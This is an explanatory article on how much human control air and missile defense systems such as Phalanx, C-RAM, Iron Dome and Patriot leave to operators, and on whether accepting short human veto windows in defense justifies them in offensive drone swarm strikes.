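# Human veto in air and missile defense and in offensive drone swarm strikes

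## Human veto and the question of the time limit

Air and missile defense weapons shoot down incoming missiles, rockets, artillery shells and aircraft. Some can detect an incoming object and fire at it without a person ordering that shot, while an operator watches and can stop them. Militaries have accepted this arrangement since the 1980s, largely because people often can't react fast enough to order each shot. Armed drones that hunt in groups could bring the same arrangement to attacks. The drones would find a target and notify an operator that they will hit it, and the operator would have a short time to refuse. Officials and scholars disagree about whether the use of this arrangement in defense is a good reason to accept it in attack.

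When a missile flies low over the water, a warship's radar may detect it only seconds before impact. If the crew has set the ship's gun to fire automatically at anything that behaves like an attacking missile, the gun fires unless a sailor at a console halts it. If the sailor halts it by mistake, the missile will probably hit the ship.

In an offensive strike, a group of armed drones might be flying over a country road when one drone's camera finds a parked vehicle. The software classes it as a military truck and sends a remote operator a message that the group will strike unless the operator objects before a countdown runs out. The vehicle isn't moving or shooting at anyone. If the operator objects by mistake, the truck will quite likely still be there a minute later, and the drones can look again.

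### The weapons

Phalanx is a real example of the ship's gun, a radar-guided weapon that protects the ship carrying it against missiles that have got past the ship's other defenses. C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar) protects bases on land from those projectiles. Iron Dome protects Israeli towns and other chosen sites from short-range rockets and shells. Patriot protects troops, bases and cities from aircraft and missiles, over a much wider area than a gun can cover.

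A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves with little individual piloting. A large group of drones isn't necessarily a swarm. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine sent roughly 100 small drones against Russian airbases in Operation Spider's Web, but pilots reportedly flew them one to a drone, as Burak Oktenli notes in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), so people did the coordinating. In a swarm, one person oversees many aircraft that handle the flying and coordination themselves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this arrangement in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment program. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, a single mission commander in that program supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

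### Consent, veto and the veto window

Writers on autonomous weapons sort them by the human's role in "the loop", the cycle in which a weapon system finds, selects and attacks a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a human approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a supervising human stops it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human involvement in the individual attack.

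When the operator does not respond, a weapon with a human in the loop holds fire because it needs consent, while a weapon with a human on the loop attacks because the operator has only a veto. Automation researchers also call the veto arrangement management by exception. If five alerts arrive together and the operator has time to examine only one, the other four targets go unattacked under a consent rule, but under a veto rule the weapon attacks them without human review. A broken radio link has the same effect, although designers can program a weapon under a veto rule to hold fire when it loses contact.

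The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, set out a scale with five levels, running from most human control to least:

1. A person thinks through the target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person picks from it.
3. Software picks the target and a person has to approve the attack.
4. Software picks the target and a person has limited time to veto.
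5. Software picks the target and attacks with no person involved.

Consent is level 3 and veto is level 4, while Sharkey's ideal is level 1. In one of his examples, a man firing a rifle can look like a hostile fighter, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. Sharkey worries that people build a confident story out of whatever evidence is in front of them, a habit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman summed up as "what you see is all there is." Looking around corrects this habit but takes time, which is why time matters so much to Sharkey.

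Level 4 includes very different situations, though, because a person with two seconds to object and a person with two minutes both have "restricted" time. They differ in their veto window, which is the time between a weapon's signal that it will engage a target and the last moment at which a human can stop it.

In a hypothetical ten-second veto window, an operator who needs three seconds to notice the alert and find it on the screen, and one more to press the button, has six seconds left for judgment. If six drones announce strikes at the same moment, the windows run in parallel, and one operator has less than two seconds per target even before subtracting the time to notice the alerts and press the button. A rule that guarantees ten seconds per strike therefore guarantees very little unless it also limits how many strikes one person supervises at once.

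Sources disagree on which label fits the defensive weapons already in service. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry, places Phalanx and Iron Dome out of the loop because a human may be able to control them but can't monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. By the definitions above, a Phalanx firing on its own is on the loop, because a sailor can halt it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also raises the question of how short the window can get before the right to object stops counting as control.

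*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), an ethics paper, argues for prohibiting out-of-the-loop weapons while accepting some on-the-loop ones under restrictive conditions. Anyone who holds that view needs to know whether a weapon with a two-second veto counts as on-the-loop or out-of-the-loop.

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even when an operator supervises it and can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this widely shared definition covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. They find it too broad for most purposes and suggest specifying, as the case demands, which functions the machine performs, whether it targets people or objects, whether it moves,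 and whether it belongs to a swarm.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, take a similar position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They propose asking how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. They also distinguish between the decision to start a military operation, the process of choosing targets within it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. The loop terms, as defined here, apply to the last. A human commander still decides to launch a swarm even if no human approves its individual strikes. But the commander may make that decision long before the strikes and far from them. The research institute SIPRI (2020), working with the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this distance in time, space and understanding as the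 central concern about autonomy in weapons.

### Why swarms push toward a veto

One person can't steer thirty aircraft. *GURU* describes the human's job with a large team of aircraft as setting the mission's intent and limits, handling exceptions and giving authorization, while the aircraft do whatever has to happen quickly. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) gives a four-step scale of swarm autonomy. In the first step, a human operates the swarm manually. In the second, the swarm often depends on human instructions. In the third, it runs by itself most of the time and informs the human of important events, and in the fourth it is fully autonomous.

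That last setting is close to a veto. If the swarm already reports important events and carries on by default, its designers can have it report a coming strike in the same way. They can also make it wait for human approval before it attacks, even if it flies, divides up the search and avoids collisions on its own, because automating flight and automating the decision to strike are separate design choices. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* also warns against too much autonomy. More autonomy lightens the human's workload, but people who grant a swarm more autonomy than its abilities warrant come to rely on it too much, and performance can drop.

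Oktenli adds that someone makes these choices before the swarm takes off. He describes several rules by which a group of drones can arrive at one action. The group may engage only when each drone meets its own threshold, it may count a mission as a success when enough drones reach their targets, whatever happens to the rest, or a lead drone may coordinate while the others follow. In choosing a rule, engineers and commanders also fix the point at which a human judgment comes in, if there is one. If the design doesn't call for a human decision, there will be none to find when the strike is reviewed.

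Much of this is not yet in the field. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, can complete a strike by itself, but only after a human has selected the target. The human therefore consents to the strike before the automated flight begins. Lundgren and Wood describe swarming as a technology that is not yet fully mature.

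The United States, though, is moving toward a larger role for AI. Transformer reports a $100 million Pentagon prize for drone swarms that take spoken commands. In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg's account, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the document as looking ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them in current practice. The doctrine concerns targeting in general, and the quoted passage doesn't mention swarms. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present.

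### The question, and what "precedent" can mean

When a ship defends itself against a missile, the missile's arrival sets the deadline for a human veto. Better radar can add a little time, but the crew cannot extend the deadline once the missile is in view. In a drone strike, a programmer or commander sets the length of the operator's countdown, and could often have chosen a longer one or required the operator's consent. This is not always possible, because the attacker also runs short of time if a truck may drive off, a launcher may fire or a radio link may fail.

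Does accepting short veto windows when an incoming threat imposes them justify accepting them when the attacker can often choose their length? Lundgren and Wood observe that defensive force is generally easier to justify. They also say that it is hard to divide weapons into offensive and defensive ones because so much depends on how they are used. The same drone can guard one base and later attack another, so it is safer to apply the word "defensive" to engagements than to weapons.

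People who cite air defense as a precedent may be making any of three claims, and the claims need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that militaries already use weapons that fire without a human order for each shot. The evidence for it is strong. Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. His example was Phalanx, whose operator can switch on the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. The practice is therefore not new, but that does not settle whether anyone should adopt it elsewhere.

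Another claim is that law or policy allows the practice. The Pentagon's directive does make special provision for certain defensive weapons. But permission for one use may not extend to another, and practice doesn't guarantee permission. Armies laid anti-personnel landmines for decades, and most states have since banned them by treaty.

The claim that needs the most evidence is that the arrangement has worked. A veto has worked only if supervisors noticed the machine's mistakes and stopped them in time. Hitting the right targets is not enough. If a ship runs its gun on automatic for twenty years and no sailor ever halts it, the gun may have made no mistakes, nothing may have come near enough to test it, or nobody may really have been watching. The gun's long service and the navy's approval don't show which explanation is right.

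Positions differ on how far the accepted use of supervised automatic fire in air defense serves as a precedent. The first extends it to offensive strikes, including strikes by swarms. The second limits it to defense against incoming threats, where the threat determines the time available to respond. The third and most skeptical treats air defense itself as a warning against relying on any short veto window, in defense or attack.

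## How Phalanx, C-RAM, Iron Dome and Patriot are supervised

Air defense can be a precedent for a short veto only where the weapon fires unless its crew stops it. Phalanx and Patriot each have a setting that works this way and another in which the weapon waits for an order. American C-RAM crews have generally had to authorize fire themselves, which is consent rather than a veto, however few seconds they have. Sources disagree about whether Iron Dome's crews have a veto or must consent.

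All four systems follow roughly the same sequence in an engagement, described in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of the human role in air defense. A radar detects an object, and software works out its speed and path and compares the path with the zones in which the weapon may fire. Some systems also send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as IFF (identification, friend or foe). The crew consults its rules of engagement. If several threats are coming in, the computer ranks them. Then the weapon fires, either on the operator's order or on its own while the operator watches.

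Bode and Watts also warn that militaries keep many technical details secret and change their rules of engagement to suit the situation. A weapon may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use, so its capabilities are weak evidence of how crews operate it.

### Phalanx

Navies began to worry about low-flying missiles in 1967, when missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and by 2017 more than 850 had gone to over twenty countries, according to Bode and Watts. Each unit has its own radars, computer and 20-millimeter rotary cannon on a single mount, so it can engage a target without help from the rest of the ship.

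Phalanx's search radar sweeps the air around the ship. When it finds an object, a tracking radar takes over and the computer tests the object's motion. The object counts as a threat only if it is approaching, its speed is within set limits, and its path could bring it into the ship. An airliner climbing away doesn't meet these conditions. The test doesn't check identity, so a friendly aircraft that flies at the ship the way a missile would can count as a threat. The crew has to deal with identity mostly beforehand, by keeping friendly aircraft out of the way and by deciding whether the gun should be in automatic mode at all.

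In automatic mode, the gun opens fire once a track passes the test and comes within range. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring them together. When the target is destroyed or no longer threatens the ship, the gun stops firing and the system resumes its search. In manual mode, the console displays a recommendation to fire, but the gun fires only when the operator presses the button. The operator therefore has a veto only in automatic mode, since manual mode requires their consent to fire.

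The operator exercises that veto with a hold-fire control, which keeps the gun from opening fire or breaks off a burst. It can't stop bullets already in the air, and recent versions of the gun fire about 75 a second. Knowing when to press the control is hard because the information on the operator's panel comes from the gun's own radars. An operator who doubts that information needs other evidence, such as a lookout's report or a call from the ship's combat center, and there is seldom time to ask for it once the gun has picked a target.

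Official and press accounts of Phalanx seem to contradict each other. Lord Astor told the House of Lords for the British Ministry of Defence in November 2014 that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx acquire their own targets, but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". In August 2025, Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* said the current Phalanx shoots at fast incoming objects without needing human permission or input. Bode and Watts quote both Lord Astor's answer and British military doctrine, which describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx destroys incoming rockets within "very limited parameters".

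The accounts are consistent if Astor was describing how British crews used the gun and Defense One was describing what it can do. Astor may also have counted the order to switch on automatic mode as the authorization, in which case the British crew gives one permission for all later shots and can then only veto them. It is unclear from his words which he meant. Taken literally, his account means British Phalanx is a consent weapon, but it doesn't cover other navies. Horowitz's example of an operator who has switched on the algorithm is still the strongest case of a veto.

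### C-RAM

C-RAM's gun is a Phalanx on a trailer. It uses much the same radars and computer to shoot at rockets and mortar shells instead of antiship missiles, but its surroundings are different enough that its makers and users had to change how it is supervised.

The land version of the gun fires shells that self-destruct in the air after a short flight, because missed bullets that would fall into the sea from a ship would fall on people around a base in or near a city. The Army also connected the gun to other radars that detect launches farther out and sound an alarm across the base, so the system is useful even when the gun never fires. Friendly aircraft were the hardest difference to accommodate. A captain can often keep the air around a ship clear, and Defense One notes that gunfire over open water is unlikely to cause a disaster for bystanders. At a busy air base, helicopters, transport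 planes and drones fly all day, and a helicopter coming in to land may cross the line between the gun and an incoming shell.

American forces have generally required a person to release C-RAM's fire. The radars detect the shell, and the computer predicts where it will land and aims the gun. An operator in a command post, working under an officer with authority to engage, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way and releases the gun. The operator contributes knowledge of the base's own air traffic, while the radar is better at identifying shells. If the operator doesn't act, the gun doesn't fire and the shell lands. C-RAM as American crews have generally run it therefore works by consent and isn't a precedent for a veto.

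The hardware doesn't require a human release. The British doctrine that Bode and Watts quote describes the gun as acting automatically, and its references to rockets and self-destructing rounds fit a gun on land better than one at sea. The same equipment can therefore operate under a veto if a commander allows it. The American military had an automatic mode available but added a human release when its own aircraft were overhead.

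Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed the distinction between approving a shot and vetoing it "can in practice collapse", because an operator with a few seconds can do little more than go along with the computer. They have a fair point about the quality of the judgment, since three seconds is too short for careful thought whether the button means "fire" or "stop". But the default still matters, because a weapon that needs approval won't fire if the operator is distracted, while one that needs a veto to stop it will. Bode and Watts also class weapons that need human approval as "on the loop", which is one reason the same weapon gets different labels.

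As the number of attacking drones grows, so does the pressure to let land-based defenses fire without human approval. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a conference in August 2025 that he wants defenses that identify a threat and then select the right interceptor themselves. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. He was describing a goal, so his remarks aren't evidence that crews already work this way. He also put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomous weapons alone. Defense One reports that the Marine Corps has begun training with a vehicle-mounted system that can track threats much faster than a person can and then jam or fire on them, and that a contractor is adding more autonomy to it.

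### Iron Dome

Iron Dome selects which rockets to intercept based on where each one is likely to land. Once an unguided rocket's motor burns out, its path depends on its speed, gravity and the air, so the computer can predict the point of impact after the battery's radar has tracked the rocket for a short time. The computer compares that point with a map of areas the military has chosen to protect. The battery lets the rocket fall if it is heading for a field or the sea. If it is heading for a town, the computer works out where an interceptor missile could meet it.

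Ignoring rockets predicted to land harmlessly saves interceptors, which cost far more than the rockets they destroy and can run out during a large barrage. It also means that the most common automated decision may be not to fire. People decide beforehand which areas to protect, and the software applies that decision to each rocket. If the prediction is wrong, an operator who only watches the screen lets the rocket hit a house, so a human check on the decision to ignore a rocket would have to prompt the operator to launch an interceptor.

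Sources disagree about the operator's role when a rocket threatens a town. The *Warfare* entry classifies Iron Dome as an out-of-the-loop system. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx offer "an opportunity for a human override", which describes a veto. Human Rights Watch wrote in a 2012 report that discussed both weapons that the human role, if any, was limited to "accepting or overriding the computer's plan" within seconds. Bode and Watts quote both organizations.

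"Accepting or overriding" could mean that Iron Dome's operators have either consent or a veto. A battery could also offer both settings, as Patriot does, and switch to the faster one under a heavy barrage. Israel doesn't publish the battery's operating manuals, and the advocacy groups weren't writing about what happens when the operator doesn't respond. The public evidence therefore doesn't support citing Iron Dome as a proven example of a working veto. It is a better example of software sorting targets by consequence before a person gets involved.

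### Patriot

Patriot is the best documented of the four, mainly because of the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual that the Army first restricted, then cleared for public release in 1994. The Army has upgraded Patriot's software several times since 1987, so the manual is a better guide to how the designers set up supervision than to today's settings.

A Patriot battery's radar and launchers are unmanned, and the crew sits in a control station on a truck. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, which describes a crew of three. Two supervise the air battle and the third handles communications. Under the 1987 manual, one supervisor starts and monitors engagements and the other makes sure the battery doesn't fire on friendly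 aircraft. A battalion command post coordinates up to six batteries and can order or stop their engagements.

#### Identifying the track

The crew's first important choice is how to identify tracks. In manual identification mode, every track starts out as unknown and an operator assigns its identity. In automatic identification mode, the software adds points when a track behaves as a friendly aircraft should, for instance by flying along an agreed safe corridor or answering an IFF query. It subtracts points for signs of hostility, such as coming from an area marked as hostile. Every few seconds, the software converts the total into an identity on a scale from friend to hostile. The Army wrote three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight could be identified differently depending on which set was in use.

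Operators can overrule the software by entering an identity by hand, which replaces the computed one. The main exception is an aircraft that answers the military's secure query, which becomes a "true friend" whatever the operator had entered. The Army preferred automatic identification because the software labeled tracks faster and more consistently than people did, which left operators free to look at the unusual ones. But operators have to notice a wrong label before they can correct it, and the label determines most of what happens next.

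Commanders then limit what the battery may shoot, for its whole sector or for particular blocks of airspace. Under "weapons hold", Patriot engages nothing automatically, though an operator can still order fire on a hostile track. Under "weapons tight", automatic mode covers only hostile tracks. Under "weapons free", it also covers unknown tracks, so Patriot can fire on an aircraft that neither a person nor the software has identified as hostile, if the aircraft appears to threaten something the battery defends and nobody intervenes.

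#### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

The software ranks eligible tracks in a queue by what they threaten and how much time is left, and it updates the ranking every second. The crew's screen shows the order from when an operator last called up the queue. A blinking track number indicates that the order has since changed, but an operator has to call up the queue again to see the new order.

In semi-automatic mode, the queue is a recommendation, and the battery fires only when an operator orders the engagement. This requires human consent, so it isn't a precedent for a human veto.

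In automatic mode, the console shows the time left before the battery engages each track in the queue. The Army built in an "operator override time", which the battalion or battery could set from 0 to 30 seconds. A track must stay in the queue at least that long before the software fires. When the override time is the only thing delaying a launch, a dash appears next to the countdown.

The setting adjusts the length of the veto window. At 30 seconds, an operator could plausibly question a track's identity or call the battalion. At zero, the software reserves no time for review, although other delays might still leave some. So even in air defense, people chose part of the window's length, within the time the threat allowed. A setting longer than that doesn't help, because the battery would have to fire before the review was over or fail to protect what it is defending.

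Later doctrine kept the default and the override. The U.S. Army's public manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) again distinguished between software that carries out engagements itself and software that waits for a command, and added that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision.

#### From the launch decision to the intercept

Just before launch, the software checks whether the crew or a higher command has ordered a stop and whether the track's identity has changed. It also queries the aircraft one last time, and a valid secure reply cancels the engagement. If the query equipment isn't working, the software skips that step.

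A Patriot crew can still stop an engagement after launching an interceptor. U.S. air defense doctrine distinguishes "cease fire", which lets missiles already in flight continue, from "hold fire", which also requires the crew to destroy them if it can. According to the 1987 manual, switching off the radar also destroys the battery's missiles in flight, but the battery loses all its tracks. A Phalanx operator can't destroy bullets by command once they have been fired. Patriot's veto window therefore covers the time before launch and most of the interceptor's flight, though the time after launch is useful only if someone learns something new during it.

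Patriot crews can also keep the software in automatic mode while holding the launchers on standby. The battery can then track and select a target but can't fire until someone returns a launcher to ready. Commanders who wanted a second look at targets did this during the 2003 Iraq war, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defense, much of it on Patriot.

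Keeping a launcher on standby is a crude way to require human consent before an automatic weapon fires. Returning the launcher to ready lets it fire at any target the software has already selected, but the person giving that order may think they are only preparing the launcher. Hawley attributes one of the two Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 partly to this misunderstanding. A rule that requires human consent has to make clear which target the person is consenting to.

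#### Which mode crews were supposed to use

Hawley recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot, in 1984, its guidance was to keep the system out of automatic mode. But the Army's 1987 manual calls automatic "the preferred engagement mode", because the Army expected future conflicts to be intense. Both can be right if the guidance changed in between, and Hawley mentions a school of thought in the Army that favored automatic mode from the late 1970s. The manual is the better evidence of official doctrine in 1987, but it leaves the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures and doesn't show how often crews followed the doctrine.

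Hawley thinks automatic mode suited Patriot badly from the start. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a missile defense system of the early 1970s whose crews gave approval and then mostly left the battle to the computer. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to confuse with them, whereas Patriot works lower, in crowded airspace. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement under way.

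The manual lists many controls, but most of them (zones, point values, weapons control status, override time) work on whole categories of tracks before the shooting starts. During an engagement, the crew can mainly relabel a track, stop the engagement or destroy the missile, and each of these depends on someone knowing which mode the system is in. Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers to rank eight supervision problems by how badly they could hurt a mission. Incomplete understanding of how the system works came first on average, and poor awareness of the system's mode came fifth. These were opinions from a small group, so they are useful mainly as evidence of what experienced crews worry about.

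Ballistic missiles are the strongest reason for keeping Patriot's automatic mode. Despite his doubts, Hawley accepts that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to direct each step. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, allowed them to fire only with its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. He considered this impractical against ballistic missiles because getting permission could take longer than the missile's remaining flight.

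### How many seconds the human gets

Distance and speed set the deadline. Suppose that a weapon detects a threat at one range and has to hit it before it reaches a second, shorter range. The threat's speed determines how long it takes to cover the distance between them, and the machine uses some of that time to track, classify and aim:

Human time = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ threat speed − machine reaction time

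Suppose a short-range gun detects a threat 6 kilometers away, must intercept it at least 1.5 kilometers away, and needs 4 seconds of machine reaction time. A threat moving at 300 meters per second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers the 4.5 kilometers in between in 15 seconds, which leaves the human 11 seconds. At 900 meters per second it takes 5 seconds, which leaves the human 1 second. Tripling the speed cuts the human's time by more than 90 percent because the machine's reaction time stays the same.

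Each additional kilometer of radar detection range gives the operator 3.3 more seconds against the slower missile but only 1.1 against the faster one. To give the operator 10 seconds against the faster missile, the gun would have to detect it at about 14 kilometers instead of 6.

Some other short-range systems would leave the operator less time than the 4-second figure implies. Bode and Watts report that several, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper gun, take around 6 seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. With 6 seconds in place of 4, the operator would have 9 seconds against the slower missile. A gun with this reach would be 1 second too late to stop the faster one, even without a human decision.

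The formula also gives the maximum time a human could have for review, and the actual time may be shorter. A weapon that fires at the first opportunity leaves less time than one that waits.

For missile interceptors, the last useful range depends on the interceptor's flight time. Patriot's software uses what the 1987 manual calls "time-to-last-launch," which is the time the threat needs to reach the defended place minus the interceptor's flight time. When this margin reaches zero, the battery must launch immediately or it will be too late to stop the threat. In semi-automatic mode, the operator should order fire before then.

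Public figures allow a rough estimate of how long a Patriot crew has to intervene. Bode and Watts list a radar range of 150 kilometers and an intercept range of 20 kilometers against ballistic missiles. A short-range missile falling at 1,500 meters per second, an assumed but plausible speed, would cover the 130 kilometers between them in about 87 seconds. Assuming 15 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 10 for the machine's reaction, the crew would have about a minute. An aircraft flying at 300 meters per second would take more than seven minutes to cover the same distance.

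The one-minute estimate is probably too optimistic. Manufacturers tend to measure advertised ranges against large, steady targets at favorable heights, and a radar may detect a small warhead only at a much shorter range. The crew would have a little longer, though, if the battery intercepted the missile closer than its maximum of 20 kilometers. The contrast with aircraft is more reliable than either number. The crew has minutes to respond to a high-flying plane that the radar detects far away, so a shortage of time is a weaker reason for automatic mode against aircraft than against ballistic missiles. Low-flying aircraft can reduce that time by staying hidden behind the horizon or the terrain.

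The time available to intercept a rocket depends on how far it travels. Israel's Home Front Command has told residents beside the Gaza Strip that they have about 15 seconds to reach shelter after a siren, and residents of Tel Aviv that they have about 90. These warning times roughly indicate how long a battery has to intercept. Assuming the computer needs 4 seconds and the interceptor 8, a crew defending a border town has about 3 seconds to accept or reject a launch, and a crew defending Tel Aviv has more than a minute. Requiring human approval for every launch would reduce protection far more at the border than in Tel Aviv.

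Mortar shells aimed at a base are an intermediate case. A shell might stay in the air for 25 seconds after detection and be within the gun's range for the last 6. If the system took 4 seconds to react, the C-RAM operator would have about 15 seconds to check the airspace and clear the gun to fire.

| Weapon and mode | If nobody acts | What the human does | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | It fires | Holds fire | About 11 seconds against a missile at 300 m/s and 1 second at 900 m/s (illustration) |
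| Phalanx, manual | It doesn't fire | Orders fire | The same seconds, spent on deciding to shoot |
| C-RAM, as American crews have generally run it | It doesn't fire | Checks for friendly aircraft and releases the gun | About 15 seconds for a shell with 25 seconds left to fly (illustration) |
| Iron Dome, rocket heading for open ground | It doesn't fire | Marks the protected areas beforehand | No decision needed during the flight |
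| Iron Dome, rocket heading for a town | Sources disagree | Accepts or overrides the computer's plan | About 3 seconds near Gaza, more than a minute for Tel Aviv (illustration) |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | It doesn't fire | Orders each engagement | Until the last useful moment to launch |
| Patriot, automatic | It fires | Relabels the track, stops the engagement or destroys the missile in flight | An override time of 0 to 30 seconds (1987 manual), plus most of the interceptor's flight |
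| Patriot, automatic with launchers on standby | It doesn't fire | Returns a launcher to ready | Until the last useful moment to launch |

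## The case that air defense precedents extend to offensive strikes

Phalanx and Patriot, in their automatic modes, fire unless someone stops them. Some officials, military lawyers and scholars see no reason to reject the same arrangement when a weapon is used to attack. Most of them are arguing against a treaty banning autonomous weapons or a rule requiring human control of every strike, and they cite air defense to show that such a rule could also cover weapons that militaries have relied on for decades. They seldom say outright that Phalanx justifies a swarm with a ten-second veto.

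The United States has repeatedly argued that air defense precedents extend to offensive strikes at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Lawyers with official experience have made the same case. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) at the U.S. Naval War College. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, who wrote *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), include a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. Brown's *Out of the Loop* (2016) is blunter, arguing that opposing these weapons isn't much use because they already exist and machines may suit the task better than people.

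Put together from these works, the argument runs:

1. Some weapons already select and engage targets while a human can only veto.
2. States accept those weapons.
3. The law of attack makes no exception for defense.
4. Attackers also face enemies that act at machine speed.
5. So the supervision that is acceptable in defense is acceptable in attack.

Militaries accepted a human veto alone in air defense largely because people were too slow to order each shot. This reason extends to offensive strikes only through the claim about machine speed, so the case for applying the precedent depends mostly on that claim.

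### Weapons that already fire under a veto

Schmitt and Thurnher's examples of human-supervised weapons are Patriot, Iron Dome and Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers. In their view, these differ substantively from fully autonomous weapons only in that a human watches them closely and can override them.

Anderson and colleagues, like Sharkey, place the veto one step beyond consent on a scale of increasing automation. At their next step, the weapon fires on its own unless expected collateral damage exceeds a set level, in which case it needs permission. Engineers who can build a weapon with an override can probably reprogram it to work without one, which is partly why Anderson and colleagues think a ban would be hard to enforce. The veto therefore also looks like a weak safeguard, since an army could remove it without outsiders noticing.

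In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States argued that what matters is whether people rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, however sophisticated its reasoning is. By that test, Phalanx and a hunting drone are in the same category. But Phalanx selects a target by checking an object's speed and path, while a drone over a road has to identify a parked vehicle. A good record at checking motion is therefore weak evidence that software can identify vehicles.

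Anderson and colleagues concede much of this. They describe existing systems as generally defensive, aimed at other machines, and used where the risk to civilians is small, but they still expect many more such weapons, for a variety of missions. Anderson and Waxman (2017) repeat the concession and the forecast in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*.

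Some offensive weapons are closer to a drone strike than ship defense is. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes Harpy, an Israeli weapon that users program before launch to circle over an area and destroy the radars it finds there. *Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025), a U.S. Army major's proposal for massed drone attacks, reports that Azerbaijani commanders in the 2020 war with Armenia set up zones where drones could engage with no human in the loop. If Bolen is right, machines already choose targets in attack, and the argument doesn't need ship defense to establish that. But neither case is evidence that a veto works, because the operator has no veto in either. Radars can also be detected by their transmissions, unlike a parked truck.

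### What states have accepted

American officials have treated state practice as a guide to what is sensible. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) drew on that practice to identify ways autonomy could spare civilians. Later that year, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* named Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as weapons for which less human involvement may be more appropriate, because the machine can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Officials expected more such situations as the technology improves.

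Two years later, the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) recommended automating target selection and engagement to make attacks faster and more precise, and referred delegates to a slide show on C-RAM. C-RAM is an awkward model for a veto because American crews have generally authorized its fire themselves.

The same government had earlier kept these weapons out of the debate. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), American diplomats said that existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not lethal autonomous weapons, because the talks' mandate covered "emerging technologies". Excluding old weapons from a future treaty doesn't rule out learning from them. But a state that raised no objection to Patriot because of that exclusion hasn't agreed to anything about drones that hunt for targets.

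States still don't agree. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that over 70 states at the March 2026 session supported a binding standard such as "meaningful human control", which would require humans to understand and be able to direct each use of force. The American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

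Mako and Al-Thani illustrate the American position by noting that a counter-drone system in a dangerous area may need less human input than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it looks for a target) in a crowded city. They read the American standard as one that could allow a short veto window in some attacks, but accepting such a window in air defense doesn't establish whether it is appropriate over a city.

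### One law for attack and defense

The law of armed conflict applies the same targeting rules to defensive and offensive fire. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that many states have joined, counts violence in defense as an attack. A Patriot crew, like a bomber crew, must therefore distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

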